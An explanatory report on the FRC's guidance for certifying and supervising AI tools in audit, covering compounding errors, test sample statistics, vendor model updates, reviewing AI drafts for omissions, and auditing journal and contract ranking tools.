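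This arithmetic can overstate the risk of error, because a later step may catch an earlier mistake, but it can also understate how serious the errors are. The FRC uses the term "amplification risk" for the risk that a small error grows as other components process it. For example, if the first step reads pounds as dollars in a master agreement, every order under that agreement may have the wrong value.

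Information can also become distorted when every component works as intended. A finance director writes that the company should meet its loan conditions in June if a refinancing goes through. A summary shortens this to "expects to meet its loan conditions in June", and a later step records no concern about the loan. Each change looks small, but the condition about the refinancing has been lost. Errors can also occur when data passes between components. One component writes 4 March as 04/03/2026, and the next reads it as 3 April. If the company's year ends on 31 March, this moves a sale into the wrong financial year.

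In an agentic tool, the orchestrator's instructions can also change during a long task. If the task fills the space the model has for text, the system compresses earlier material, including the instructions, so "Find unrecorded liabilities, including disputed ones" might become "find unpaid invoices". The FRC calls this drift in the model's understanding of the goal. One of its remedies is to require the system to keep a record of the goal, its current state and key intermediate outputs.

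The FRC also recommends removing unnecessary steps and placing checks early, before other components build on a mistake. Certification should therefore test both the individual parts and the tool as a whole, because testing each part separately cannot reveal faults that arise between them, and testing only the finished output may not show where a fault began.

### Four groups of safeguards

The FRC sorts the safeguards against deficient output into system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

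Developers can prevent some errors by having the model send arithmetic to a calculator, requiring a citation for every statement, rejecting figures outside a plausible range, and referring uncertain cases to a person. They can also have a second model check the first. This works better if the models differ, because two copies of the same model are more likely to miss the same errors.

Certification provides evidence of how well the design works. Staff education covers when to use the tool, how to instruct it and where it tends to fail. Governance makes some of that advice mandatory, for example by requiring staff to use prompts from a central library. The FRC suggests that firms may want tighter rules if errors could seriously harm the audit, if small changes in a prompt alter the results, or if reviewers cannot reliably spot mistakes. People then review and oversee the tool's work on a particular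 client's audit.

More of one safeguard can justify less of another because an error does harm only if the tool makes it and nobody catches it. If a tool gets 4% of items wrong and reviewers catch three-quarters of those errors, 1% of items stay wrong. A tool that gets 1% of items wrong would leave the same number of errors without any review. The FRC reasons similarly that a lighter review may be appropriate if a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. It adds that a fuller review may be needed if staff write their own prompts, because the central tests are then less informative about what the tool will do.

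This trade has limits. Design and testing tend to remove the obvious errors first, leaving those that look plausible. A firm that cuts its tool's error rate from 4% to 1% therefore has to measure separately how many of the remaining errors reviewers catch, because it cannot assume they will still catch three-quarters. The FRC suggests that some activity from each group may be appropriate for every tool, which is a reason not to drop any group entirely.

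A safeguard against one risk may not reduce the others. Even if the lease tool is accurate, an auditor can mistake its output for a full summary of the contract. Training, review by colleagues and clear explanations in the output reduce that risk. The FRC suggests that an explanation could include references to sources and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it generates as text. The references are probably more useful because an auditor can check them, while the written reasoning may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. To keep its methodology compliant, the firm needs the methodology's writers to work with the tool's developers.

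### Certification from inputs to release

The certification team starts with what goes into the tool. If the firm has given a model extra training on its own data, the team can examine that data. It can also check that the prompts in a central library are clear and that reference sources, such as a database of accounting standards, are complete and up to date. It cannot check prompts that staff have yet to write, which is a reason to have a central library, though no library will cover every reasonable question.

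The team then examines the tool's architecture, or how its components fit together, and whether that arrangement can do the job consistently. If a scanned page is illegible, for example, the team would want to know whether the lease tool stops, flags the page or treats it as blank. The team should also review the logic of any component the firm built itself.

Tests of the output come next, and the FRC gives them particular weight because a firm can seldom see everything inside a language model. For the lease tool, a sensible set of cases would include:

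- **Ordinary cases:** standard leases with clearly labelled break options.
- **Edge cases:** a 300-page lease, a handwritten amendment, or an option that appears only in a side letter.
- **Diverse cases:** shops, offices and warehouses, with different landlords and drafting styles.
- **Known weaknesses:** clauses that earlier versions misread, or questions that the tool tends to answer too confidently.
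- **Ambiguous cases:** clauses that specialists themselves find unclear, to see whether the tool refers them to a person.

Ambiguous test cases need a different pass criterion. The hypothetical firm in the FRC's contract example deliberately includes some, and expects the tool to ask for help with them. A confident answer would count as a failure even if it were correct.

Unlike break options, which can be counted, much of what tools produce has to be graded. The FRC recommends structured criteria to limit bias and inconsistency. Before specialists see a tool's summary, they might list the points it must include, because a fluent summary can influence their idea of what was important. Two people can then grade the summary separately and discuss where they differ.

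Before seeing the results, the firm should decide how many errors it will accept and how serious they may be. The FRC sets no figure and does not demand perfection. The tolerance depends on what the team will do with the output and how thoroughly a person will check it. In the FRC's board-minutes example, the firm would have accepted fewer errors if its auditors did not also have to read the minutes. An overall error rate is rarely enough, because missing one break option in a head office lease may matter more than missing ten in leases for car parking spaces.

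A firm may also release the tool to a few teams before completing certification. These teams often carry out the full conventional procedure alongside the AI version, as KPMG did in its FTSE 250 trial. This protects the audit and lets the firm compare the results directly. But a pilot on small, simple clients, where mistakes do the least harm, will not show how well the tool works on a multinational.

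### What a test result supports

The FRC does not prescribe a sample size for testing, so the calculations here use ordinary statistics rather than a regulatory threshold. They concern misses, the errors that lower a tool's recall.

Suppose testers give the lease tool 59 leases that they know contain a break option, and it finds all 59. If the tool really missed 5% of break options, it would find any one of them with probability 0.95. The chance that it would find all 59 is

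**0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048**

which is just under 5%. With a higher miss rate, a perfect score would be even less likely. The result therefore supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Fifty-eight leases would fall just short, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051.

The confidence level describes the test's reliability. If a tool's true miss rate is 5% or more, this test will wrongly pass it less than 5% of the time. A pass does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular tool is good enough, because that probability also depends on what the firm knew about the tool beforehand.

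Suppose the tool misses 10 break options in 200. The observed miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher. The upper limit is the true miss rate at which the chance of 10 or fewer misses falls to 5%. That limit is about 8.3%, so the test supports a weaker claim than the smaller test with no misses.

| Known positive cases | Misses | Observed miss rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
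| 59 | 0 | 0% | Just under 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 1.1% | Just under 5% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | About 4.5% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | About 8.3% |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | Just under 1% |

Small tests that allow no misses also reject many good tools. A tool that misses only 1% of break options would fail such a test of 59 cases about 45% of the time. A larger test that allows a few misses is fairer, provided the firm sets the limit in advance.

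Repeating the test until the tool passes undermines the calculation. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 39% chance of getting at least one perfect score in ten tests, each using a fresh set of 59 cases. A similar problem arises when developers adjust prompts to fix errors in a test set and then report the improved score on that set. They need new cases for the final test.

All 59 cases must contain a break option. If only one lease in ten has one, specialists would have to read about 590 leases to find enough, which may be the most expensive part of the exercise. The calculation also ignores false alarms, so a useless tool that reports a break option in every lease would score perfectly.

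These results do not carry over to clients unlike those in the test. The calculations are valid only if the cases are independent and resemble the work the tool will do. Suppose that 180 of the 200 leases follow a standard form and 20 were individually negotiated, and that the tool misses 2 options in the standard leases and 8 in the others. The overall miss rate is 5%, but it is about 1% for standard leases and 40% for individually negotiated ones. For a hotel group that negotiates every lease individually, the relevant rate is 40%, though 20 cases give only a rough estimate.

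A perfect score can mislead in the same way. If all 59 leases came from three landlords who each use one template, the test mainly shows that the tool can read three templates. Adding more leases from those landlords would tighten the calculated limit without making the result more relevant to the hotel group. The firm has to test the tool on leases like the hotel group's or exclude them from the approved use.

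### Tools the firm cannot look inside

Most audit tools that use a language model depend on an outside developer, who may not disclose the training data or details of how the model works. This may affect how much testing the firm needs to do, but the FRC does not regard it as a reason to prohibit such tools. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) applies the same overarching principles whether a firm builds a tool or buys it.

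Undisclosed training data also makes it harder to choose test cases. A model may have been trained on published annual reports and well-known contracts, and could do better on those than on a client's private papers. New or confidential documents make a better test, if the firm has permission to use them.

A vendor may supply an independent report on its product. The FRC considers such assurance potentially valuable, but a firm may still test the tool for its own use. A report on security and software controls, for instance, would not show how often the tool misses a break option in a UK lease. If the audit firm trains the model further, the vendor's test results can also become less relevant, because the firm is no longer using quite the same model.

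Smaller firms, which have few people to test these tools, can still ask the vendor for error counts by type of document, the cases those counts are based on, and notice of any change to the model. Even a small test on their own clients' documents would then help them judge whether the vendor's results apply to their work.

Updates are harder to manage, because a vendor can replace the model inside a product without changing anything the user sees. The FRC recommends a process for monitoring updates and controlling whether and how they reach the audit tool. If the vendor allows it, a firm can stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Otherwise, the firm needs a contract that requires advance notice of updates, or a standard set of test cases that it runs regularly.

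An updated tool can get the same score as the old version but make different mistakes. For example, each version might miss 4 break options in 200, but not the same four. Staff who had learned to watch for the old version's mistakes could then miss the new ones, so testers need to compare individual cases as well as totals.

### When to test again

The FRC lists several reasons to recertify a tool: an update to a component or input that materially changes performance, a materially different use, performance problems, relevant changes to standards, guidance or the firm's policies, or the passage of time. A firm often cannot tell whether an update is material until it has tested the updated tool. A workable compromise would be to run a short standard test after every update and fully recertify the tool if the results shift.

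Monitoring can find problems that these tests miss. The FRC suggests that firms track the quality and consistency of output, patterns of failure, unexpected behaviour and the effect on audit quality. For the lease tool, teams could report each correction they make, and the central team could check whether corrections cluster by landlord or type of property. But these reports would cover only the errors people notice. To estimate how many they miss, someone has to read a random sample of leases from completed audits without seeing the tool's answers.

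### What the FRC found at six firms

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certified automated tools and techniques. The FRC requested documents in April 2024, discussed them with the firms over the summer and looked at a small sample of tools. The results, published in June 2025, therefore describe practice before most of the agent launches. At the time, the firms' generative AI was limited to aids such as chatbots, which fell outside the review's definition of an automated tool or technique.

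All six firms had a process for certifying tools before release, and all tested whether tools worked as intended and produced reliable output. Most had well-established processes, but some processes were less mature and had no written policy. Most firms recorded approval by their methodology teams. Only two used the certification template to record a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use, while the others left these to training and guidance. Omitting them from the template is a weakness if a firm approves a tool for a stated use, because the limits are part of what the firm is approving.

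Some tools could also bypass central certification. Some firms exempted tools used by only a few teams, leaving each team to assess the tool and keep a completed template on the audit file. Some templates were worded as if completing them was optional. Some older tools predated the formal process and had never gone through it, although the firms said they had tested them at the time. Other tools had been certified by a firm's global network, and some UK firms did not test these any further. The FRC considered UK-level certification an effective way to address local questions about methodology and client confidentiality.

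The good practice was mostly simple administration. Two firms required the UK owner of each tool to confirm every year whether anything had changed that might call for recertification. This fills a gap, since firms generally relied on tool owners to notice when recertification was due. One firm recertified every tool at least every three years. Another had a digital catalogue that guided teams to a suitable tool for their audit.

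None of the six firms formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. The firms generally monitored only the more widely used tools, mainly to count the teams using them, typically for licensing. One firm measured usage against targets. A usage target may help justify the cost of a tool, but it could also encourage teams to use the tool where it does not suit the client.

Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) presented the lack of monitoring as a failure. The FRC was gentler, encouraging firms to establish policies or metrics without treating its observations as an expected set of controls. The effect is also hard to measure. Nobody has a complete list of the misstatements that auditors missed, and audits that use a tool may differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison of their inspection results could be misleading.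 Still, a firm that knows only how many teams opened a tool has little basis for claiming that the tool improved their audits. Rechecking a random sample by hand would at least provide an error rate.

The firms also acknowledged that their existing processes might not cover the additional risks of AI, and they were planning changes. The FRC urged them to act as soon as possible because audits were already using AI tools. Its 2026 guidance supplied much of the missing detail. Representatives of eight audit firms sat on the working group for that guidance, so it is probably practical, but it also reflects what firms were already prepared to do.

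The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, published in July 2026, called on firms to ensure that governance, certification and monitoring keep pace with the growing use of generative AI in audit procedures. This call is not evidence that firms have begun to measure AI's effect on audits. The review also urged the four largest firms to strengthen monitoring within their quality management systems, though it did not link this to AI.

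The IAASB is publishing international guidance in stages. IAASB (2026) reported on roundtables with 243 participants, who wanted help applying its quality management standards to new tools and more consistent interpretation by regulators. The board released the first part of its response on 11 November (IAASB, *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*). It covers basic concepts, the life cycle of a tool and how to assess quality risks, and it adds no requirements. The guide to what firms should do before deployment is due in January or February 2027, and the guide to monitoring after deployment is not due until July or August (IAASB, *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*). The later guide covers the stage at which the FRC found no formal measure of audit quality at any of the six firms.

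## Reviewing text that AI has drafted

Certification shows how often a tool makes errors on test documents, but a person still has to check whether each draft is right about the client. The FRC's 2026 guidance has about a page of general advice on reviewing output. It lists what a reviewer should evaluate, and a worked example on board minutes adds detail.

### Fourteen correct statements

Suppose a packaging company has a £12 million bank loan that falls due in 2029. The loan agreement contains a covenant, a condition the borrower must keep meeting. Operating profit has to be at least three times interest, and the bank tests this every quarter. In September the ratio was 2.6. The breach gave the bank the right to demand immediate repayment, and the bank did not waive that right until January, after the December year-end. Under international accounting standards that is too late, so the company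 has to show the whole loan as a current liability. The auditors also have to ask whether the company could have kept trading if the bank had called in the loan.

An auditor uploads the loan agreement, the company's four quarterly certificates to the bank, and the bank's letters. The tool drafts a two-page memo containing 14 factual statements, each cited and correct, including the due date, the covenant and the December ratio of 3.4. The memo concludes that the company met its covenant at the year-end and that the loan is long-term, but it omits the September quarter.

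The audit manager reads the memo, finds it clear, opens three citations and sees that they match. The manager corrects a misspelt name and signs. This is a sign-off in name only, because none of these checks could have revealed the breach, and neither could opening the other 11 citations.

### Why citation checks miss omissions

Checking an AI draft's citations can expose invented statements, and often distorted ones, but it can't reveal facts that the draft leaves out, because the check starts from the draft. Auditors face the same limit when they test ledgers. They can find sales that never happened by looking for a shipping document behind each ledger entry, but they have to start from the shipping documents to find sales that the company failed to record.

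*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions in AI summaries, also notes that the source can support every statement in a summary that leaves out an important condition, and that the omission leaves no text to verify. According to Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, finding omissions requires going through the source, deciding which facts matter, and checking whether the summary covers them. Deciding which facts matter takes expertise, and a citation check doesn't include that step.

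The best measurements of errors in AI-drafted text come from medicine, because hospitals already use AI to draft notes and summarise patient records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Lin and colleagues report that ten physicians gave written feedback on 147 AI summaries and flagged 46 omissions but only 5 hallucinations. That count includes only the omissions the physicians noticed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports accidental omissions in 18% of 356 drafted notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. However, 7 notes had potentially serious omissions and 9 had potentially serious hallucinations, so omissions may be more common without being more dangerous.

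Using a second AI model as the checker, one of the safeguards the FRC suggests, is of limited help in finding omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note had a single error and the other did not. They measured how reliably AI checkers scored the flawed note below the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The checkers reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the question did not produce usable detection. Making the model list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the note helped, but the two best methods still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

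The evidence on people is less one-sided. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors, finding roughly a quarter to a third of each. A likely explanation is that people miss both when they read a fluent draft quickly. If so, checking citations would help them catch more factual errors but not more omissions.

Reviewers need to read the source, but they can still miss what an AI draft leaves out. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, gave three clinicians the source documents and asked them to mark important content missing from AI summaries. Without assistance, the clinicians found about half of the omissions listed in an answer key that another AI model had produced. The percentage would differ for auditors reading loan agreements, but a firm shouldn't assume that someone who has read the source has found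 everything.

### Working through a review

The first consideration is the reviewer's competence, which for the FRC means being able to identify the likely deficiencies. General audit and accounting knowledge is enough for some uses, but others need a specialist. Knowing the relevant part of the client's business also helps. A trainee can confirm that a citation in the loan memo matches the certificate, but may not realise that the memo needs four ratios. This is awkward for firms because the tool now does the drafting that trainees used to do, and the trainee is often the obvious person to check it. One answer is to have the trainee check the citations and a more senior colleague check completeness.

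Before opening the draft, the reviewer should write down what a complete answer would contain. For the loan memo, that means the due date, any security, each covenant, the result of every quarterly test, any waivers, and anything that has happened since the year-end. A specific question such as "what was the ratio in September?" is much easier to answer than "is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues got better results from AI checkers by making much the same change, though that is only indirect evidence that it works for people.

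The next step is to count the items in the draft. If the AI was given four certificates, the memo should contain four ratios, and twelve sets of minutes should produce twelve entries. This test is crude, but it catches large failures that good prose can hide. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an AI-drafted review that left out eleven of its assigned papers, although the AI's work had seemed competent at first.

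The reviewer then reads the source, marks what matters and looks for each point in the draft, which is how they find the September certificate. They check the draft against the cited passages only after that, reading enough of the surrounding text to see whether a qualification has been dropped. Figures, dates and phrases such as "subject to" need care. The FRC also expects the reviewer to consider whether the draft is consistent with itself and with what they know about the company. A memo that mentioned a waiver but no breach, for instance, would have to be missing something.

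A reviewer can correct some errors by hand, but the September breach invalidates the memo's conclusion, so they have to reject the analysis and redo it. Adding a sentence about the breach above a paragraph that still calls the loan long-term would make the memo worse. The reviewer should also find out why the tool missed the certificate, because if the cause was a poor scan, other scanned documents may be missing too. Asking the tool for a new draft is often quicker than rewriting, but the reviewer has to check all of it because passages that were right before may have changed.

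The person who used the tool performed the procedure, so their check of the draft is part of preparing the working paper and doesn't replace the supervisor's review. The engagement partner is responsible for that review, and XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, notes in its guide to ISA 220 (Revised) that the partner may get information for it from others in the team or the firm. That information should include which text the AI drafted and which sources the person who used the tool read. Otherwise, the senior and the manager may each rely on the other to read the certificates.

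### The FRC's board-minutes example

The hypothetical firm in the FRC's example wants help with the routine task of reading a year of board minutes for signs of risk. It is particularly worried about omissions, distortions and hallucinations.

Before summarising starts, each passage of the minutes gets a fixed identifier. The model has to cite an identifier for everything in the summary, which makes it less likely to invent content and lets the auditor go straight to the passage. The model then summarises single meetings, identifies themes across the year and produces a combined summary, with a separate prompt for each stage. The search for themes can reveal a problem that builds slowly. For example, a board might note late payment by a large customer in March, approve longer credit in June and replace the credit controller in October, which together raise the question of whether the customer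 will ever pay. Splitting the work also gives the model less to handle at once, so it leaves out less.

Specialists, not auditors, write the prompts, and an auditor who wants to change one can consult a central technical team. The prompts instruct the model to follow the headings in the minutes, to include only what the minutes contain, and to include a matter if its relevance is in doubt. The last instruction makes the summary longer, but an auditor can skip an irrelevant paragraph in seconds. The firm also picks a model that can process the full set of minutes, and allows answers long enough that the model does not have to oversimplify.

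The firm's methodology still requires the auditor to read the minutes and use them to check that the summary is complete and accurate. If part of the summary conflicts with what the auditor knew about the company, or affects the risk assessment, the auditor must study the cited passages more closely. The firm's guidance only suggests that the reviewer should be a team member with an appropriate understanding of the company.

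The firm considered a more complex system that might, in theory, write summaries so consistently good that nobody had to read the minutes. It decided against this because of "significant uncertainty" about whether current models could do it, and because a simple tool plus a human reader seemed a more efficient way to get enough confidence. The doubt about models dates from March 2026 and may weaken as they improve. The efficiency argument should last longer, because proving that a tool almost never omits anything important takes a great deal of testing, while one company's minutes are short enough to read. That argument is weaker for large sets of documents, since few teams could read 40,000 contracts.

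Even if the auditor reads every page, the summary shows where to slow down, points out themes that run across meetings and makes passages easy to find again. The FRC's example doesn't estimate the hours saved. Bedi and colleagues tested a related kind of help, software that flags passages a summary has probably missed. The share of omissions that either the clinician or the software picked out rose from 50% to 79%, while the time per review stayed at about 11 minutes. Their study was small, but a firm might reasonably expect a board-minutes tool to help auditors find more in the same time.

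An auditor who reads the summary first may then look mainly for what it mentions. The FRC's example does not specify the order of work, and a sensible compromise is for auditors to spend ten minutes listing the topics they expect, based on last year's audit and recent conversations with management, before opening the summary. The firm is concerned that auditors will misuse the summary by treating it as a full account of the company's year and skipping other work on risk, so its training explains what the summary covers and where it fits in the risk assessment.

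### How deep the review should go

Requiring an independent reading of every piece of AI text would remove most of the reason for using the tool. The FRC bases the extent of review on the risk of deficient output that remains after other safeguards, how far review can reduce that risk, and the harm an undetected error would cause. In practice, firms can choose between three depths of review.

| Depth of review | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Where it is enough |
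|---|---|---|---|
| Read the output only | Contradictions, poor logic, anything the reader already knows to be wrong | Plausible inventions, and omissions the reader has no reason to suspect | Rewording the auditor's own notes, or drafting a request for documents |
| Check the cited passages | Inventions and most distortions | Omissions | Narrow factual questions, or background research that other work supplements |
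| Form an independent view first | Omissions as well, if the reviewer is competent and has read the source | Whatever the reviewer also overlooks | Summaries that support a conclusion, memos on significant judgements, lists of risks |

An auditor can check notes that AI has reworded by reading only the output, because the auditor knows what the notes meant. Reading the output is not enough when it contains facts the auditor has never seen elsewhere.

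The FRC's 2025 guidance describes using a language model to research a company's environment during risk assessment, a use that suits a citation check. If the team checks every output against its cited source, the FRC accepts that it may well be appropriate to document less about the tool. The team still can't treat the research as a complete survey of the industry, because checking what the tool found doesn't show what it missed.

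How deeply an auditor should review the text depends on how they will use it, so the same document can need more or less review. An auditor who asks the tool for the loan's interest rate to recalculate the year's interest only needs to read the cited clause and any amendments to it. For the memo on whether the loan is long-term, the same auditor needs to have read the certificates.

### Lists of risks

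Omissions do the most harm in a draft list of places where the accounts might be wrong, because the team plans its testing around that list. ISA 315 (Revised 2019), the binding international standard on risk assessment, requires the auditor to identify the risks of material misstatement, and the partner and other key team members to discuss where the accounts are vulnerable. An AI-generated list can inform that work. The FRC warns against mistaking the output of a risk assessment tool for a conclusion, and suggests that reviewing such a list may involve identifying potential risks oneself.

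It is better to do this before seeing the tool's list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave AI reviewers lists of correct answers after either adding two wrong entries or removing two right ones. A small model caught 71% of the wrong entries and 10% of the missing ones. A larger model narrowed the gap only by proposing many unsupported additions. The reviewers were AI models with little information, so the figures can't be applied precisely to auditors, but the difficulty is easy to recognise because someone checking a list judges the entries on it and has no prompt to look for missing ones.

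The partner, the manager and perhaps a senior each list the risks they see from what they know of the company, then compare their list with the tool's. The team needs a reason to drop any risk that only the tool listed. Risks that only the people listed often come from information nobody uploaded, such as a finance director who has become evasive on the phone. Some risks should be on any list. ISA 240, the standard on fraud, requires auditors to treat the risk of managers overriding controls as significant in every audit, and to presume a fraud risk in revenue unless they can justify setting the presumption aside.

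The packaging company example shows why the team has to make its own list without the tool. Managers who breached a covenant in September have a strong motive to inflate profit in December, and a ratio that jumps from 2.6 to 3.4 in one quarter is suspicious. If the tool missed the September certificate when it drafted the loan memo, it may well leave this risk off its list of risks too. A reviewer who compared only the memo and that list would then find nothing to question.

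## Supervising AI that ranks items or works in several steps

A reviewer who suspects that a loan memo leaves something out can read the four certificates. Reading everything is impractical when a tool has scored 10,000 journals and given the team 300 to test. Anything the tool missed is among the other 9,700, which the team used the tool to avoid reading. The manager, the partner and eventually the inspector will mostly look at the same 300.

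Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 journals are problem entries, meaning ones an auditor would want to pursue, and that the 300 that the tool selects include 18 of them. The team pursues the 18 and clears the other 282. If the ledger instead held 60 problem entries and the tool selected the same 18, its recall would be 30% instead of 90%, but the team would test the same 300 journals, get the same results and write the same working paper.

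A tool that ranks entries can have a very high hit rate and still miss whole kinds of anomaly. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five kinds of anomaly in four real client ledgers and compared the top-ranked postings from nine detection methods. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three methods had an average of 98 planted anomalies in their first 100 postings, but at least 95.8 of those 98 were of one kind: postings to an account that the company had never used before. An auditor working down the list would have learned almost nothing about extreme amounts or unusual pairs of accounts. A fourth method found about a third as many anomalies, but they were of more kinds. No method put more than 15% of the entries with a new contra account (the account on the other side of the entry) in its first 100 on any ledger.

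These percentages are weak evidence about any particular commercial tool, because planted anomalies are not real frauds and an odd posting is often innocent. But they show why a team can't judge a ranking by how many of the selected items turn out to be interesting.

### Journal testing

Auditors test journal entries because a manager can often falsify the accounts with just a few of them. The traditional method applies fixed rules, such as selecting every entry posted at night. *AuditCopilot* (2025), a paper on using language models for this work, reports that these rules flag a huge number of entries, many of which are false alarms.

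In the FRC's June 2025 example, a hypothetical firm auditing a listed retailer adds an AI model to the rules. The model looks for entries that are unusual compared with the rest of the ledger. The firm keeps the rules because the model could miss postings to an account the company shouldn't use if the company makes them regularly. A rule listing the account combinations that the firm's technical specialists consider suspicious can still catch those postings.

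One tool combines the results of rules and a model. A rule gives a yes or no, while the model scores each entry by how unusual it is, so the firm has to decide how much weight to give each result and what total makes an entry high risk. An entry that breaks one rule, or that the model scores as only slightly unusual, may stay below the threshold. The firm sets these values using both theory and trials on data. The new tool usually selects about as many entries as the old method or fewer, although the firm did not set out to shorten the list.

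For each entry the model flags, the auditor can see which features contributed most, such as an amount that is uncommon for that description at that time of day. If the model is a neural network, an added technique produces the explanation by relating inputs to outputs. The explanation is enough to help the auditor choose a suitable test, though it doesn't reveal the network's internal workings.

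The auditor also has to understand why it was reasonable for the entry to look unusual. In the FRC's example, this requirement leads the team to entries the tool had not flagged. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 journals from the last evening of the month have the description "supplier rebate". Forty-five are for about £200 and five are for about £40,000, so the tool flags the five. The team finds that £40,000 is a normal rebate from these suppliers, which makes the other 45 the unusual ones. It investigates them and finds that they are genuine transactions with the wrong description. The team concludes that none of the journals is fraudulent and records why it believes the wrong descriptions are confined to this group.

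An auditor who asked only whether the five entries were fraudulent would have cleared them and stopped. The team did better because it also questioned the ranking. But it had a clue, because the wrong descriptions had distorted the scores of journals that the tool selected. The team would not have had this clue if the fault had affected only unselected journals.

People exercise judgement at two stages. Before any audit, the central team picks the model, writes the rules and sets the weights and threshold. On the audit itself, the engagement team decides whether the ledger data are complete and accurate enough to use, and whether a risk of material fraud remains that justifies using the tool. It then investigates the selected journals but does no ranking itself.

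### Contract review

In the FRC's March 2026 example of contract scoring, a language model makes some of the judgements used in the ranking. It extracts risk indicators from each sales contract. Some are either present or absent, such as a refund clause or a term longer than a set limit. Others need interpretation, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually, or whether the amount the customer will pay is too uncertain to record in full. The model evaluates each of these with a separate prompt and can consult a library of technical material.

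The example gives no weights for the indicators, so the scores and threshold here are hypothetical. A refund right scores 3, a term over three years scores 2, and uncertain payments score up to 5, with a threshold of 6 for testing. A five-year contract with a refund right and a mildly uncertain bonus scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so the auditor tests it. But if the contract calls the refund "a credit against future orders" and the model doesn't extract it, the score falls to 4 and the contract drops out of the sample. To prevent this, the firm writes prompts that allow for different terminology and tests the tool on contracts that use it, but no step on the audit itself is designed to catch the mistake if it still happens.

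The auditor considers only whether the output as a whole fits what the team knows about the company. The FRC reasons that, because nobody corrects individual classifications, the tool's performance in certification tests is a good proxy for its performance in use. That is reasonable if the client's contracts resemble the test contracts. Most of the human control over this ranking therefore took place before the audit began.

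Specialists in revenue accounting choose the indicators and weights, based on their experience of which contract terms cause trouble. The certification team then calculates whether various combinations of indicators, some real and some hypothetical, would cross the threshold, and asks the specialists whether the results look right. To set the threshold, the firm decides how much assurance it needs about revenue, allows for what its other procedures will provide, considers how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts, and works out how good the selection must be to supply the rest. These steps don't produce a number automatically. The hypothetical firm's main concern about its methodology is that it will overrate the tool and so believe the procedure gives more assurance than it does.

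The audit team decides whether the contracts meet the firm's conditions for using the tool, answers any questions the tool refers to it, and tests the sample. It can see which indicators each selected contract triggered, so it can aim its tests at them. The team is also responsible for contracts below the threshold, which the FRC notes is easy to misunderstand. While testing the sample, auditors must watch for signs that the rest may be riskier than expected. For example, if three selected contracts have side letters that none of the indicators covers, low-scoring contracts may have them too.

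### The controls a person has

| Control | Who exercises it | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators and weights | Central specialists, before the audit | Known risks that the tool would otherwise ignore or underrate | Risks that nobody thought of |
| Threshold | Central specialists, before the audit | Borderline items | Items that the tool scored far too low |
| Reasons shown for each selection | The auditor who tests the item | Selections that rest on bad data, and tests aimed at the wrong risk | Unselected items, whose scores nobody examines |
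| Consistency with knowledge of the client | The partner and manager | A ranking that leaves out a whole area they know to be risky | Single misses |
| Tests of unselected items | The audit team | Widespread failure | A few misses in a large population |
| Alertness to systematic error | Everyone who tests selected items | Faults that also affect the selected items | Faults confined to the unselected items |

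The first two controls depend on how developers present the data to the model. In the tests by Gronewald and colleagues, three methods found new accounts easily because each account had its own column in the data. New contra accounts were represented only by how often they occurred, and the same methods mostly missed them. A specialist who approves "unusual accounts" as an indicator should therefore ask which accounts the tool can recognise as unusual.

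Knowledge of the client is most useful for predicting what the tool should flag before it runs, because someone who reads the list first will probably find reasons why it looks sensible. If the retailer opened an online marketplace in June, the manager can write down beforehand that some of the high-risk journals should concern it. If the tool then lists 300 journals and none are from the marketplace, that needs an explanation. Perhaps the marketplace keeps its records in a separate ledger that nobody uploaded.

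Neither worked example includes routine tests of unselected items. In the journal example, the team looks at some only because a clue points to them. A firm may want to add such a test, but it should know how much it can learn from the test.

### What a sample of the unselected items can show

Return to the 10,000 journals. The tool has missed 2 problem entries, which are somewhere among the 9,700 it did not select. An auditor draws 60 of the 9,700 at random and reads them. The sample avoids the first missed entry with probability 9,640/9,700 and, if it does, avoids the second with probability 9,639/9,699. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

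**1 − (9,640/9,700 × 9,639/9,699) ≈ 0.012**

or about 1.2%. For an even chance the auditor would have to read about 2,840 journals, and for a 95% chance about 7,530, by which point the tool has saved very little work.

The same 60 journals become more informative as the number of misses grows.

| Problem entries left among the 9,700 | Chance that a random 60 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% |
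| 20 | 12% |
| 97 (1%) | 45% |
| 194 (2%) | 70% |
| 485 (5%) | 95% |

If a random sample of 60 entries contains no problems, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 470 problem entries remain. This is useful for checking whether the tool has broken down, for instance by scoring all of one subsidiary's entries as harmless because it can't read their descriptions. It is almost worthless as evidence that the tool caught nearly everything. Someone falsifying the accounts may need only one large entry, so a random sample may be least likely to find the misses that matter most.

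If the sample turns up a problem, the team can't dismiss it as bad luck. One problem in a sample of 60 suggests about 160 in the whole population of 9,700. The true number may be 2, but the team can't tell that from the sample. ISA 530, the international standard on sampling, requires auditors to investigate the cause of each misstatement they find and, in a test of details, to project the misstatements onto the population.

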